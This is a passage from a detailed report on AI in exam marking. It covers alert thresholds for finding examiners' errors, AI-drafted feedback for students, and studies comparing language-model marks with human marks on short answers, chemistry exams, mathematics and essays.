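Moving from the high threshold to the middle one means reading 448 more answers to find 60 more errors, or about 7 readings per error. Moving from the middle to the low threshold takes about 23 readings per extra error. Picking answers at random would take 33 readings per error, so the alerts add little by then. At three minutes a reading, the middle threshold takes about 35 hours, compared with 500 hours for a second reading of everything. That seems worthwhile if wrong marks have serious consequences, but probably not for a weekly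 quiz.

The threshold for alerts about markers should depend on what action follows an alert. If the software flags every severity score beyond 2, it will flag about 46 of every 1,000 fair examiners each time it checks. If it flags only scores beyond 3, that falls to about 3 in every 1,000. A team leader might sensibly read a few more answers at 2 and pause the examiner only at 3.

### What happens after an alert

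A reviewer senior enough to set the mark should mark each flagged script before seeing either existing mark, to avoid anchoring. The reviewer may still expect an error because the script is in the review queue. Mixing some unflagged scripts into the queue helps with this and also shows what the alerts miss.

After giving a mark, the reviewer can look at the other two marks and any explanation from the machine. Suppose the examiner gave 5 out of 12, the machine 9 and the reviewer 6, with a tolerance of one mark. The examiner's 5 was defensible, so it should stand. Replacing it with 6 would give students with flagged scripts a second chance that other students don't get. If the reviewer gave 9 instead, the examiner probably missed something, and the mark should change. Williamson adds that reviewers must be confident in weighing the merits and likely risks of human and machine marks. A senior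 examiner who has never seen how the machine goes wrong may trust it too much or too little.

Correcting the script may be enough for a single wrong mark, but repeated errors are a reason to look at the examiner. Williamson suggests that a marker could be sent for further standardisation training after a large discrepancy. According to Ofqual's guidance, boards may also check and correct an examiner's earlier marking when the examiner fails on a seed.

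Deciding how far back to re-mark takes judgement. If an examiner did well on Tuesday's seeds and badly on Thursday's, re-marking everything since Tuesday is a reasonable start. Adding half a mark to each of the examiner's scripts would be quicker, but it would take the system beyond level 1.

### Experience at Zurich and in the exam boards

The University of Zurich tried outlier detection with its own grading platform. The pilots covered five exams from 2024, and people did all the marking, according to the university's *Evaluation*. Three groups of graders used the platform to mark their real exams, and the other two cases, in law and mathematics, were tests. Answers ranged from short responses in finance to political science essays of up to 900 words.

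University of Zurich's *Grading Platform* describes a system that used GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet to score each answer on every criterion in the mark scheme before the graders started. The system stored these scores but never showed them to graders. After marking, it compared the human grades with groupings suggested by the AI, and gave an answer a high outlier score if its grade didn't fit its group. Graders could sort a table by outlier score or look at a chart of similar answers coloured by grade.

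Graders' opinions were mixed, according to the University of Zurich's *Qualitative Analysis*. The political scientists used the outlier scores and found answers with high outlier scores worth reviewing. The finance graders liked being able to flag and filter answers. In law, the feature didn't fit the usual review, which concentrates on borderline cases. That objection is reasonable, since a one-point error at the pass mark can matter more than a five-point error in the middle of a grade. Graders also asked for easier access to similar answers for comparison.

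Some graders in these interviews found the feature useful, but their opinions can't establish how many of the outliers were wrong marks. The comparison also wasn't fully independent, because the platform highlighted passages that seemed relevant to each criterion while people were marking. In the law pilot, highlighting could miss a different form of the same German word, such as "Spezialprävention" in place of "spezialpräventiv". If a missing highlight led a grader to overlook a point that the AI had also missed, the outlier score would stay low.

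Exam boards have been cautious. AQA's chief executive, Colin Hughes, said in 2023 that AI could check examiners "pretty much tomorrow morning" but that a lack of public confidence was holding it back, Booth reports in *Only public confidence stopping us from using AI in marking, says AQA*. The next year AQA planned a trial on live data from the summer exams, Tes reports. AQA hoped eventually to find problem markers early enough to correct the problems during marking, but this trial was for research only and could not affect results.

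Ofqual particularly supports work on AI for quality assurance, and some tools that only detect deviations in a teacher's grading are exempt from the high-risk rules in the EU's AI Act. Seeding is still the main on-screen check that Ofqual's 2026 guidance describes.

### How alerts fail

Some unflagged scripts still have wrong marks, which examiners can easily overlook. In the cohort, 9,305 scripts raise no alert, and 90 of these (about 1%) have wrong marks, compared with 3% of all scripts. If appeals keep revealing errors in unflagged scripts, the alerts are missing too many. Sampling can reveal this earlier, but a sample of 300 unflagged scripts would contain only about three errors, so examiners would need a large sample or several years of results.

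An alert system can fail unnoticed, since few alerts may mean either good marking or a broken check. Pearson, one of England's exam boards, uses moderators to review samples of coursework that teachers have marked. It had an automated check to ensure that moderators identified cases that might need further review. Pearson changed the check in 2011, intending the change to be temporary, and discovered only after a complaint in 2025 that it was still in place. Ofqual fined the company £420,000 (Kenney, 2026, *Pearson fined over 14-year failure to spot marking check issue*). Pearson could not determine whether any results were affected, because the students' work was no longer available. Planting a few known errors every session would be a simple way to test such a check. If the software normally raises 700 alerts and this year raises 40, somebody should find out why before assuming that marking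 has improved.

Alerts can also push correct marks towards the average. Suppose an examiner correctly gives full marks to an unusual proof and the machine gives it half marks. If the reviewer accepts the machine's mark, the student loses marks because the proof was original. Even if the reviewer keeps the examiner's mark, the examiner may learn that unusual marks get questioned. If an alert requires a difference of more than four marks, giving 4 out of 8 never triggers one, because the machine's mark can't be more than four away. Signs of this problem include fewer very high and very low marks after alerts begin, and reviewers who nearly always move marks towards the machine's.

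Outlier tests compare examiners with each other, so they cannot detect a fault that all the examiners share, such as marking 0.6 too low. Seeds will reveal the fault, but only if the definitive marks are right. If the mark scheme omits a valid method, the examiners, the senior examiners who set the definitive marks and a machine using the same scheme may all refuse credit for it, and no alert will go off. The evidence then has to come from elsewhere, such as examiners' questions about the same answer or complaints from a school that teaches the method.

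Alerts may also fall unevenly on different groups of students. Williamson recommends monitoring whether some groups have more discrepancies, perhaps because they make different kinds of error or use different language patterns. An alert can help a student if a careful second reading corrects a mistake, but it can do harm if reviewers defer to a biased machine or the review delays results. A group with few alerts may be worse off if the examiners and the machine share a bias against it, because its wrong marks go unnoticed. The board therefore needs to know how many alerts each group receives, how many of them led to a changed mark, and how many errors turned up among the group's unflagged scripts.

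Finally, alerts are a way of monitoring staff as well as marks. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* cites a study of 28 computing graders who used the same mark scheme but barely agreed with each other, and were inconsistent even when re-marking their own work. With so little agreement, an alert about one "unusual" grader means almost nothing. Even with better marking, alerts are a poor basis for deciding pay or dismissal until someone has read the answers. Examiners who know they could lose work over a single alert have good reason to mark cautiously, or to take special care over any answer they suspect is a seed. If accuracy on seeds is much better than on double-marked answers, this may already be happening. Examiners should be able to see the answers behind an alert and challenge the definitive marks. A successful challenge could also help the board find other students who lost marks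 for the same reason.

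## Level 2: feedback drafted by AI, marks given by people

At level 2, a person reads every answer and gives every mark, while a language model drafts the feedback for students. The appeal is that this could save time. Copeland (2026) calculates in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback* that, for a single assignment, reading 50 essays of 1,500 words and writing 200 words of feedback on each comes to 85,000 words, nearly the length of Orwell's *1984*.

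Level 2 saves less of this than it may seem to. The lecturer still has to read 75,000 of the 85,000 words. The AI takes over only the writing, which is the slower part, and the lecturer then has to read what it wrote. Long drafts can use up much of the saving. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a Cambridge-led study of psychology essays at three British universities, found that human feedback averaged 100 to 200 words and that AI feedback was three to eight times as long. At 250 words a minute, reading 600-word drafts for the cohort's 10,000 answers would take 400 hours, while reading 200-word drafts would take 133. The sample prompt in *Feedback with AI*, a guide for university staff, sensibly specifies fewer than 200 words.

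### When the AI writes the draft

A department has to decide when the AI drafts the feedback. The AI can comment on a script before the marker has looked at it or after the marker has settled the mark. It can also write up the marker's own notes without receiving the script.

Having the AI draft feedback before the marker opens the script is convenient, but it's the worst order for the independence of the mark. Even without a number, a phrase such as "clear but largely descriptive" may match one band of the mark scheme so closely that the marker has in effect seen a suggested mark. *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* (2026), by Jisc, a British non-profit that supports technology in education, calls this "unintentional steering". Colleges and universities in Jisc's year-long pilot of AI marking and feedback tools reported it as a concern, not as a measured effect on marks.

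In one approach that worked in the pilot, the marker read the work and made notes before seeing the AI's draft, then gave the tool those notes for a second draft. It would be safer for the marker to record the mark before seeing the first draft too, because notes like "decent structure, thin evidence" fit several marks, and the draft can still influence which one the marker chooses.

If the AI drafts comments only after the mark is final, it can't influence the mark. Times Higher Education published a proposal for a pilot in which staff mark and comment as usual, and the AI then adds further feedback for students who opt in. The marker may occasionally want to reopen a mark because the draft mentions a paragraph they skipped. That's reasonable if they reread the script and base their decision on it rather than on the draft.

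When AI only writes up a marker's notes, the marker still decides both the mark and the reasons for it. *LSE Principles and Guidance for AI-assisted Marking & Feedback* (Gordon and Walker, 2025), which sets out rules for a pilot year at the London School of Economics, leans towards this approach. Staff may not upload student work without explicit permission, and the pilot excludes dissertations. In one of its scenarios, a lecturer with more than 100 essays to mark in two weeks writes an anonymous summary of which criteria each student met and roughly how well. Microsoft's Copilot turns the summary into feedback, which the lecturer then corrects. Another lecturer dictates comments because typing is painful, and a third photographs handwritten notes.

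The drawback is that the model doesn't receive the essay. If the feedback includes a detail about the essay that wasn't in the notes, the model made it up.

| Order | What the AI receives | Can the draft sway the mark? | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft before marking | Script and mark scheme | Yes | The marker adopts the draft's view of the script |
| Draft after marking | Script, mark scheme and usually the mark | Only if the marker reopens the mark | Reasons the marker never had |
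| Write up the marker's notes | Notes and mark scheme | Only if the marker reopens the mark | Padding and invented detail |

In the running cohort, people get 300 of the 10,000 marks wrong. Feedback written after marking, or from notes, leaves that number unchanged. Drafting feedback before marking could raise or lower it. Suppose the drafts give a misleading impression of 1,000 answers that markers would otherwise have marked correctly, and markers follow them one time in ten, adding 100 wrong marks. If the drafts also prevent 60 of the original 300 errors by alerting markers to something they would have missed, the total is 340. These numbers are invented, but a department could measure its own by giving all its markers the same seeds, showing the drafts to a random half of the markers before they mark, and comparing the two groups' errors.

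### Practice work and work that counts

An assignment is formative if it is for practice and summative if the mark counts towards a result. Jisc's *Formative First* (2026) recommends starting with formative work, where feedback is the main purpose and students can use it while learning the topic. Students in the pilot accepted AI more readily as a learning companion than as an assessor. Some institutions used the saved time to set extra exercises.

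Mistakes are also easier to correct in practice work. If a lecturer discovers that the AI told half the class to change a correct formula, they can tell the class the following week. In work that counts, feedback mostly explains the mark, and a false explanation is harder to take back because a student may already have accepted a mark they should have challenged. Jisc still warns that practice is not a "no stakes" use, since misleading comments can harm learning. For example, a student who picks up a wrong method in March may still be using it in the June exam.

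The pilot involved 38 UK colleges and universities, according to Jisc's *New findings highlight the benefits of a collaborative approach to AI*. The pilot's advice rests on community sessions, feedback forms and conversations, so it is better evidence of what staff found workable than of what students learned. Tom Moule of Jisc still said a role for AI in summative assessment was "a long way off" in Times Higher Education's *AI marking trial ‘not looking to replace humans’*. Student Voice AI's *Jisc’s pilot reflections favour formative uses of AI feedback* (2026) says that a further report on the pilot, in November 2026, described the strongest uses as limited tasks such as expanding educators' notes and structuring feedback.

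The kind of comment matters as well as the kind of work. *A Tripartite Feedback Framework for AI-Assisted Assessment of Complex Reports* (2026) separates comments on presentation, on facts and procedures, and on the quality of the reasoning. It allows AI a role in checking facts, under strict conditions, but leaves judgements about reasoning to people. The framework is conceptual and has no supporting data, but it fits the difference in how long comments take to check. A marker can confirm in seconds that a reference lacks a page number, but to confirm that "the argument lacks depth" they have to think through the argument, and by then they could have written the comment themselves.

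Singapore's education ministry has built Markly, a tool for giving feedback on practice work. Tushara (2026) reports in *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays* that geography teachers in secondary schools and junior colleges can already use it, and that some secondary schools are piloting it in English, history and social studies. Ghazali Abdul Wahab, an English teacher in the pilot, first marked three to five scripts in detail and fed them into Markly so that its comments would follow his style. Teachers then review, edit or reject each suggestion before students see it.

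Ghazali's class completed six drafts of one writing task in about three weeks. He estimates that marking six rounds by hand would have taken almost a term. Markly can also give grades, but Ghazali leaves that feature off because he wants students to concentrate on the feedback. He grades the finished work without AI, so his use is level 2. It would be level 3 if he confirmed grades given by Markly.

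A real advantage of AI drafting is that it allows six rounds of feedback, which would be hard to provide any other way. But there was no comparison class, so nobody knows whether students learn more from six drafts with AI comments than from two with the teacher's own. One of Ghazali's students said the AI sometimes uses complicated terms, whereas he knows her weak spots and explains them in a way she understands.

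### Whether students learn from it, and whether they like it

The most direct evidence on learning comes from a randomised trial, though the models it tested are now several generations old. *Man vs Machine* (Chevalier, Orzech and Stankov, 2024) compared feedback from a human instructor, ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4 on two undergraduate economics courses in London. Each assignment built on the one before, for example a research proposal followed by the full project, so the researchers could judge the feedback by how well students did next rather than by how good the comments looked.

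Of the 178 students on the courses, 110 agreed to take part. An instructor marked every script without knowing which group a student was in. For students in the two AI groups, the researchers then replaced the instructor's comments with ChatGPT comments that a person had checked. Students didn't know who had written their feedback.

On the next assignment, students with ChatGPT 3.5 feedback scored 0.20 standard deviations lower than those with human feedback, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among students who had opened their previous feedback, the gap was 0.26 standard deviations, just significant at the weak 10% level. If marks have a standard deviation of 12 points out of 100, a gap of 0.26 is about 3 points. ChatGPT 3.5 also couldn't process tables pasted in as images, a handicap in assignments full of statistics.

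The trial found no significant difference between ChatGPT 4 and the instructor, but this does not show that they were equally good. The estimate for all students was almost zero, but its standard error was 0.195, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.37 to +0.39. On the same 12-point assumption, the true effect could be a loss or a gain of more than 4 points.

Less reassuringly, among students who opened their feedback, the effect of AI comments was 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations worse for non-White students than for White students, with both models. Adding up the estimates, non-White students did about 0.3 standard deviations worse with ChatGPT 4 than with human feedback, while White students did slightly better. The gap may be due to chance, because only about 70 participants across the three groups were non-White, and the researchers also looked for differences by gender, nationality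 and earlier grades. The results for the two models are not independent, because both were compared with the same human-feedback group. Still, anyone repeating the trial with current models should recruit enough students to check for the gap.

The trial can't show whether an AI draft affects the mark, because the instructor had already finished marking. It also tested AI comments that replaced the instructor's. A marker who knows the student's script should be able to improve such comments, but only by actually editing them.

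OpRaise mainly tested machine marks, but it also looked at how people react to feedback from newer models. In nine focus groups, it showed 14 staff and 11 students examples of human and AI feedback. When the examples were the same length, participants found it hard to tell which was which. Once they knew, they disagreed about which was better. Some liked longer and more detailed comments, and others thought these might be off-putting.

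The OpRaise focus groups didn't produce ratings, so they can't show how much students' opinions of feedback change when they know who wrote it. Gordon and Walker cite a 2024 study by Nazaretsky and colleagues in which students often preferred human feedback, particularly after learning who had written it, and tended to rate AI feedback higher if they wrongly believed it came from a person. They also cite a separate survey of more than 6,000 students, who valued AI feedback for being immediate and easy to understand but rated human feedback as more trustworthy. A department that surveys students about AI-drafted comments without telling them who drafted the comments will probably get higher ratings than it would if they knew.

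### A comment that contradicts the mark

Take a 12-mark geography question: "Assess whether sea walls are the best way to protect a coastline." The mark scheme gives 4 to 6 marks for a description with little evaluation, and 10 to 12 for a balanced evaluation with a named example. One student explains accurately how sea walls work, adds a line about their cost and names no place. The marker gives 5. The AI drafts this comment:

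> Your evaluation of sea walls is balanced, and you use the Holderness coast effectively. To improve, explain in more detail how the walls reflect wave energy.

The comment is fluent and polite, and a tired marker could easily approve it. Three quick checks would catch the problems.

1. Ignore the mark and guess it from the comment. "Balanced" and "effective use" of an example suggest 10 or 11, so either the comment or the 5 is wrong.
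2. Find each thing in the script that the comment attributes to the student. The Holderness coast isn't there. English geography classes often study it, which may be why the model produced it.
3. Ask whether the advice would earn more marks. More detail on wave energy would be more description, and the student would stay in the 4-to-6 band.

The marker should then return to the script. If Holderness is on an extra page that the marker missed, the 5 may be too low, and the whole answer needs marking again. If it isn't there, the mark stands but the comment has to change. Without a draft, a marker could write a better comment in about a minute: "You explain accurately how sea walls work. The question asks whether they are the best option, so compare them with an alternative at a place you have studied."

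People also write comments that don't match their marks. In another of Gordon and Walker's scenarios, a teaching assistant gives practice work enthusiastic comments but low grades, and students complain that their grades should be higher. The teaching assistant then uses AI to compare the comments with the marking criteria, and tones down the praise. This may be a better use of AI than drafting feedback, because it works like an alert and leaves the writing to the marker.

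### Faults that are harder to see

Some AI-drafted comments are accurate and consistent with the mark but don't reflect the marker's reasons for it. Suppose a marker gives an essay 11 out of 20 because the student has misunderstood the central theory. The AI, given only the essay and the mark, attributes the 11 to thin referencing and a short conclusion. Both criticisms are accurate, but the student then improves the references, misunderstands the theory again in the next essay and gets another 11.

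The AI had no part in giving the mark, so its explanation can only be a guess at the marker's reasons. A department could test a tool by asking it to explain marks of 9, 11 and 14 out of 20 for the same essay. If all three explanations are convincing, none of them is evidence of why the essay got its mark. The marker can avoid this problem by writing down the main reason in a few words before seeing the AI's draft, then making sure the final comment includes it.

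According to the University of Southampton's *GenAI-assisted marking*, AI often comments at a general level unless staff edit the result or give it detailed instructions, and its unusual wording can obscure the marker's own voice. Using AI to expand a marker's notes can make this worse. If the marker writes "good use of data" and the tool turns that into 60 words, the extra 56 contain nothing the marker observed. Markers can check for this by swapping the comments on two scripts with similar marks. If neither the marker nor the student would notice the swap, the comments are too general to be useful.

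Invented errors do more harm, because a student who trusts the comment may replace a right answer with a wrong one. *AI generated formative feedback for engineering lab reports* (2026) warns that AI output can be fluent but wrong and that students may accept it uncritically. In that project, first-year engineering students could opt in to AI feedback on a draft report, and they reviewed the feedback in small groups. Sometimes the AI reports an error because part of the student's work is missing or illegible in the image it receives. Swanson (2026), in *I Built an AI Grading Tool*, describes software that took off points for work it had missed, nearly always because a screenshot had cut off the edge of the page or the writing was too faint.

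The sum for wrong marks doesn't include any of this. If 2% of the comments in the cohort contain an invented error that the marker fails to remove, 200 students receive false information about their work, and the number of wrong marks is still 300. The department therefore has to check the comments separately. As with suggested marks, it can use planted errors, putting an invented error in a few drafts and counting how many the markers remove.

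### Telling students who wrote the comments

Swanson, a school engineering teacher, built the tool after returning from two days of field trips to about 450 ungraded assignments. It drafted both grades and comments and could return them before Swanson had seen them, which put it well beyond level 2. A student was happy about an encouraging comment that had motivated him to redo an assignment, but Swanson had never seen the comment. In April 2026 Swanson stopped the tool from returning work automatically, and now reviews every draft before students receive it.

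The comment was accurate and it worked, but the student wrongly believed that his teacher had noticed his work. Swanson also didn't know what the student had been praised for, so couldn't build on it in the next lesson. Naomi Winstone, a professor of educational psychology, makes a related point in Times Higher Education's *Academics risk ‘losing craft of feedback’ if outsourced to AI*. The study she led argues that tools which only produce comments turn feedback from a process into a product.

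Good imitation makes misunderstandings like this more likely. Ghazali says his students feel as if he is talking directly to them when they read Markly's comments. That may help them take the advice seriously, and he does review what they receive. But students can't tell from the style how much of a comment is his.

Gordon and Walker require staff to tell students when and how they use AI in marking and feedback. Some people in the OpRaise focus groups thought that "a specialised marking tool" would inspire more confidence than "AI marking". The vaguer term probably would, but only until students found out that the tool was AI.

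Jisc's *The Value of Student Consent* (2026) reports that students in the pilot responded best when they heard about the use of AI from their own teachers, who could explain the procedure and its risks. Some institutions let students opt in or out, and found this manageable with enough planning. Participants disagreed about whether consent was a valid legal basis for processing students' work, but some institutions asked for it anyway for the sake of trust. Jisc is less sure how offering a choice would scale once AI feedback became routine. Lecturers would then have to run two feedback processes for every assignment, and students who opted out might wait longer for their comments.

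Jisc's *Ethics, in Principle and Practice* (2026) describes traffic-light labels suggested by a participant from Swansea University. Green would mean no AI, and amber would mean that an educator had reviewed and extensively edited the AI's feedback. Red could mean either a quick human check or no human marking at all, which are too different to share a colour. None of the labels covers a lecturer who marks an essay alone and has AI write up the notes. A sentence would be clearer: "Your lecturer read your essay and decided the mark, AI turned the lecturer's notes into these comments, and the lecturer checked them." A department should use this wording only if its markers check every comment.

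## Testing whether a machine's marks are good enough to use

From level 3 upwards, a machine's marks can end up on a student's record, so whoever runs the system needs to know e, the share of those marks that are wrong. This is usually measured by comparing the machine's marks with examiners' marks for the same answers. The comparison can mislead because a machine may agree closely with examiners overall and still mark one kind of student wrongly every time.

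### Three measures of agreement

Exact agreement is the share of answers to which the machine and the examiner give the same mark. It is easy to understand, but it counts a difference of one mark and a difference of ten as equally bad. It can also be high when the machine doesn't distinguish good answers from bad ones. If the examiner gives full marks to 90% of answers, a machine that gives full marks to every answer has 90% exact agreement.

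The mean difference is the machine's average mark minus the examiners' average. A positive figure means the machine's marking is more lenient on average. Dividing the mean difference by the standard deviation of the marks gives the standardised mean difference, which can be compared between a 5-mark question and a 25-mark one. Errors in opposite directions cancel out, so the mean difference can be zero even when many marks are wrong.

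Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) gives more weight to large differences and allows for agreement by chance:

QWK = 1 − (observed disagreement / chance disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average squared difference between the two marks for each answer. Squaring makes a 2-mark difference count four times as much as a 1-mark difference. Chance disagreement is what that average would be if the machine's marks were shuffled at random among the answers. QWK is 1 when the marks always match and 0 when the machine does no better than the shuffled marks. The machine that gives everybody full marks has a QWK of 0, because shuffling identical marks changes nothing.

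This invented table compares an examiner's marks with a machine's on 100 answers to a 3-mark question.

| Examiner's mark | Machine gives 0 | Machine gives 1 | Machine gives 2 | Machine gives 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 24 |

The marks match on 90 answers. The machine gives one mark too many to four students and two marks too few to six, so the mean difference is (4 − 12)/100 = −0.08 marks. The observed disagreement is (4 × 1 + 6 × 4)/100 = 0.28. Pairing every examiner's mark with every machine mark gives a chance disagreement of 2.28, so QWK is 1 − 0.28/2.28, or 0.88.

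Those results are good, but suppose the six students who lost two marks all went to a school that teaches a valid but unusual method, which the examiner accepted and the machine did not. Each has lost two-thirds of the marks for a perfect answer. At the same rate, this would happen to 600 students in the cohort of 10,000. None of the three measures reveals the problem. The table does show six answers in an odd place, and anyone who reads them will soon notice that they all use the same method.

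### How much agreement is enough

The best-known thresholds come from Williamson and colleagues, the ETS researchers, whose 2012 framework sets four:

- QWK and the correlation between machine and human marks should both be at least 0.70.
- Agreement between machine and human should be no more than 0.10 below agreement between two humans.
- The standardised mean difference should be no more than 0.15 in either direction.
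- For any subgroup of students, it should be no more than 0.10.

The machine in the table passes easily, unless somebody thinks of treating the one school as a subgroup.

A correlation of 0.70 means that one set of marks accounts for about half the variation in the other (0.70² = 0.49). A fixed standard of 0.70 is too strict for some questions and too lax for others, because examiners agree more on some questions than on others. Suppose two examiners' essay marks correlate at 0.50, and their errors are independent and equally large. Even a machine that always gave the true mark would correlate with either examiner at only about 0.71 (√0.50). On a question where two examiners correlate at 0.95, a machine that correlates with them at 0.70 would be far worse than either of them.

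The two examiners should also mark the same answers as the machine, because QWK depends on how much the students differ as well as on how good the marking is. If the students in the table had been more alike, so that the chance disagreement was 0.70, the same errors would have given a QWK of 0.60. The QWK between two examiners on another exam, or in another year, therefore isn't a fair comparison.

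These thresholds are for machine marks that complement human ones. They seem lenient for a machine that marks alone, since they allow it to be noticeably worse than a second examiner.

### Short answers, calculations and proofs

Machines come closest to people on short answers with only a few right solutions. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 1,200 answers from a Spanish university exam in which students typed short computer commands. Three instructors independently marked every answer, with an intraclass correlation of 0.949. The best model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, reached 0.888 with the full mark scheme and 0.829 without it. The mark scheme helped all four models, by slightly more than the gap between the best model and the worst.

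Gemini was further behind the instructors than the gap between 0.888 and 0.949 suggests. The human figure compares one instructor with another, while Gemini's compares it with the average of all three, in which some of the instructors' individual errors cancel out. Gemini's figure also doesn't reflect any constant harshness or generosity, though Gemini had little of either. The differences in points are easier to interpret. On questions worth 0.25 to 1.25 points, the instructors differed from each other by 0.028 points on average, and Gemini differed from their average by 0.100.

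Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues' figures don't really support their conclusion that agreement falls steadily as questions get harder, and that teachers can use difficulty to decide which questions to give to a machine. Gemini's agreement was 0.894 on the easiest of four levels and 0.883 on the hardest, and Claude Opus 4.6 did better on the hardest level than on the two in the middle. They found a more convincing problem when they read individual answers. Some students had created a file in one question and used it correctly in the next, and the models took marks off because the file's name didn't match the one in the model solution. The models received each answer separately, without the earlier one in which the student had named the file.

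*Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* shows how much the type of question matters. OpenAI's o4-mini marked scanned scripts from 296 students at ETH Zurich, and its marks matched the teaching assistants' exactly on 64% of 13,616 answers. The match rate was 80% for the one question that needed a long written answer, 74% for short written answers, 65% for calculations and 33% for the one question that involved drawing on a graph.

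The model reached only 69% on multiple-choice questions, which ordinary software can mark almost perfectly. It sometimes misread which box a student had crossed. It also gave some students a negative score on a question whose mark scheme set a minimum of zero. A department with a fixed rule that already works has no reason to replace it with a language model.

The model's totals accounted for 91% of the variation in the human totals, compared with 61% to 85% on the exam's six problems, because some of the errors cancelled out. But the model also gave lower marks than the humans did, by an average of 0.08 points on each of the 46 parts, which adds up to nearly 4 points out of 60 for the average student. The 91% doesn't reflect this gap, because adding the same number of points to every student's total wouldn't change it.

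The weakest results were in university mathematics, even with some of the newest models. Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, used six versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to mark 28 scripts from an exam with seven open-ended questions. On average, no version matched the human mark on more than 22% of answers. The best version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was off by 8 points on a typical student's total, and the human totals spanned only about 30 points.

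That was with a lenient prompt, which told the models to credit valid ideas despite imperfect notation or presentation. With a stricter prompt, Gemini was nearly 13 points out. The lenient prompt reduced every model's average error, but it also made Gemini worse at ranking students, with the correlation of its totals falling from 0.58 to 0.34. With 28 scripts, that fall could easily be due to chance. Sapkota and Murshed added the lenient prompt after finding the strict one too harsh, so the improvement needs confirming on scripts not used to choose the prompt. Even so, it is worrying that a few words about leniency could move a typical student's total by several points.

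### Essays

OpRaise is the most thorough recent test on university essays. It used 761 psychology essays that 125 student volunteers at three universities had written for real assessments between 2022 and 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each marked every essay out of 100. The researchers tried 27 prompts on each model, kept the best, and combined the three models' marks into a weighted average. ai@cam (2026), the Cambridge AI programme that funded the work, published the results in May.

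| University | Essays | Same degree band | Average difference | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 marks | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 marks | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 marks | 0.33 |

The bands are the five classes of a British degree, from a first down to a fail. Band agreement is a harsh measure for essays near a boundary, since marks of 69 and 70 count as a disagreement while 60 and 69 do not. But 35% is still poor, and giving every essay the most common band could well have done better.

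OpRaise judges the Cambridge QWK to be close to what two human markers would achieve, but it bases this on the usual level of agreement for essays, because nobody independently marked these essays a second time. The results may also be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the prompts using 153 of the same 761 essays.

All three models avoided extreme marks. On average, they gave several marks too few to an essay that the examiners had put at 75, and several too many to one at 50. Some of this would happen with any second marker, because the essays that one examiner puts at 75 include a few that the examiner overrated, and a colleague would probably give those less. But a colleague's marks should still be about as spread out as the examiner's, whereas the spread of the models' marks ranged from 47% of the human spread (Gemini at Cambridge) to 82% (Claude at Nottingham).

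If a machine halves every essay's distance from a mark of 60, a 76 becomes 68 and drops from a first to an upper second, while a 36 becomes 48 and goes from a fail to a pass. The mean difference between the machine's marks and the original marks could still be zero. Prompts that described the usual distribution of marks and warned against narrowing it did not fix the problem. Rescaling the marks afterwards would restore the spread, but it would also enlarge the errors.

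*Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in 50 first-year bioscience essays. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant marked each essay on seven criteria, under four sets of instructions. Their overall marks were often close to the human ones, but there were large differences on individual criteria and individual essays. The models were more generous than humans on average, as Times Higher Education reported in *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026), but a student who had written one of the best essays would probably have lost marks. The researchers deliberately picked essays from across the mark range, so the average difference from human marks might not be the same for an ordinary class, with fewer very good and very bad essays.

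Results from school essays in Estonia are more favourable, at least for younger students. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) used essays from a national trial exam, each marked by two people. The models scored nine criteria separately, from 0 to 3, for a total out of 27. On 781 essays from 9th-year students, OpenAI's GPT-4o was 2.66 points from the average of the two human totals. The o4-mini model was 2.68 points away and was neither harsher nor more generous overall.

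On 764 essays from 12th-year students, GPT-4.1's marks averaged 4.68 points above the human average of 13.92. A prompt telling it to be less lenient reduced the gap to 4.27 points. For the younger students, the same model's marks had been only 1.71 points too high. The size of the gap therefore depended on the task, and a correction worked out on one exam would have failed on the other.

Karjus and colleagues also report that most models' totals fell within the range of the human marks more often than not. The bottom of that range is the sum of the lower human mark on each criterion, and the top is the sum of the higher. If each marker was stricter on some criteria, the range could extend well beyond both markers' actual totals.

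A statistical model built on chosen features marked punctuation and spelling at least as well as the language models did. Part of its advantage came from being able to give fractions of a mark, but the result is still a good reason to test the statistical model first, since it is cheaper and easier to explain.

| Study | Models tested | Independent human marks for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues | Gemini 3.0 Pro, GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, GLM 5 | 3 |
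| *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* | o4-mini | 1 |
| Sapkota and Murshed | ChatGPT 5.5 (two versions), Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 |
| OpRaise | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash | 1 |
| Kay and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 Instant | 1 |
| Karjus and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2 |

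Only the Linux and Estonian studies had more than one independent human mark for each answer, so they alone can be used to compare machine-human agreement with agreement between humans, as Williamson and colleagues call for. The other studies show how far the machine's marks were from one person's, but not whether a second person's would have been closer.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since these tests, so the results may well understate what machines can do now. But the later Gemini 3.8 Flash, which marked the geometry scripts described earlier, still gave some of them different totals on different runs. A stronger model should misread fewer graphs and follow more proofs. It is less clear that it would give a half-finished argument the same credit as a particular department would, because the mark scheme often doesn't specify how much to give. Anyone choosing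 a system should look for tests of the exact version on offer, and expect to run one themselves.

### What agreement leaves out

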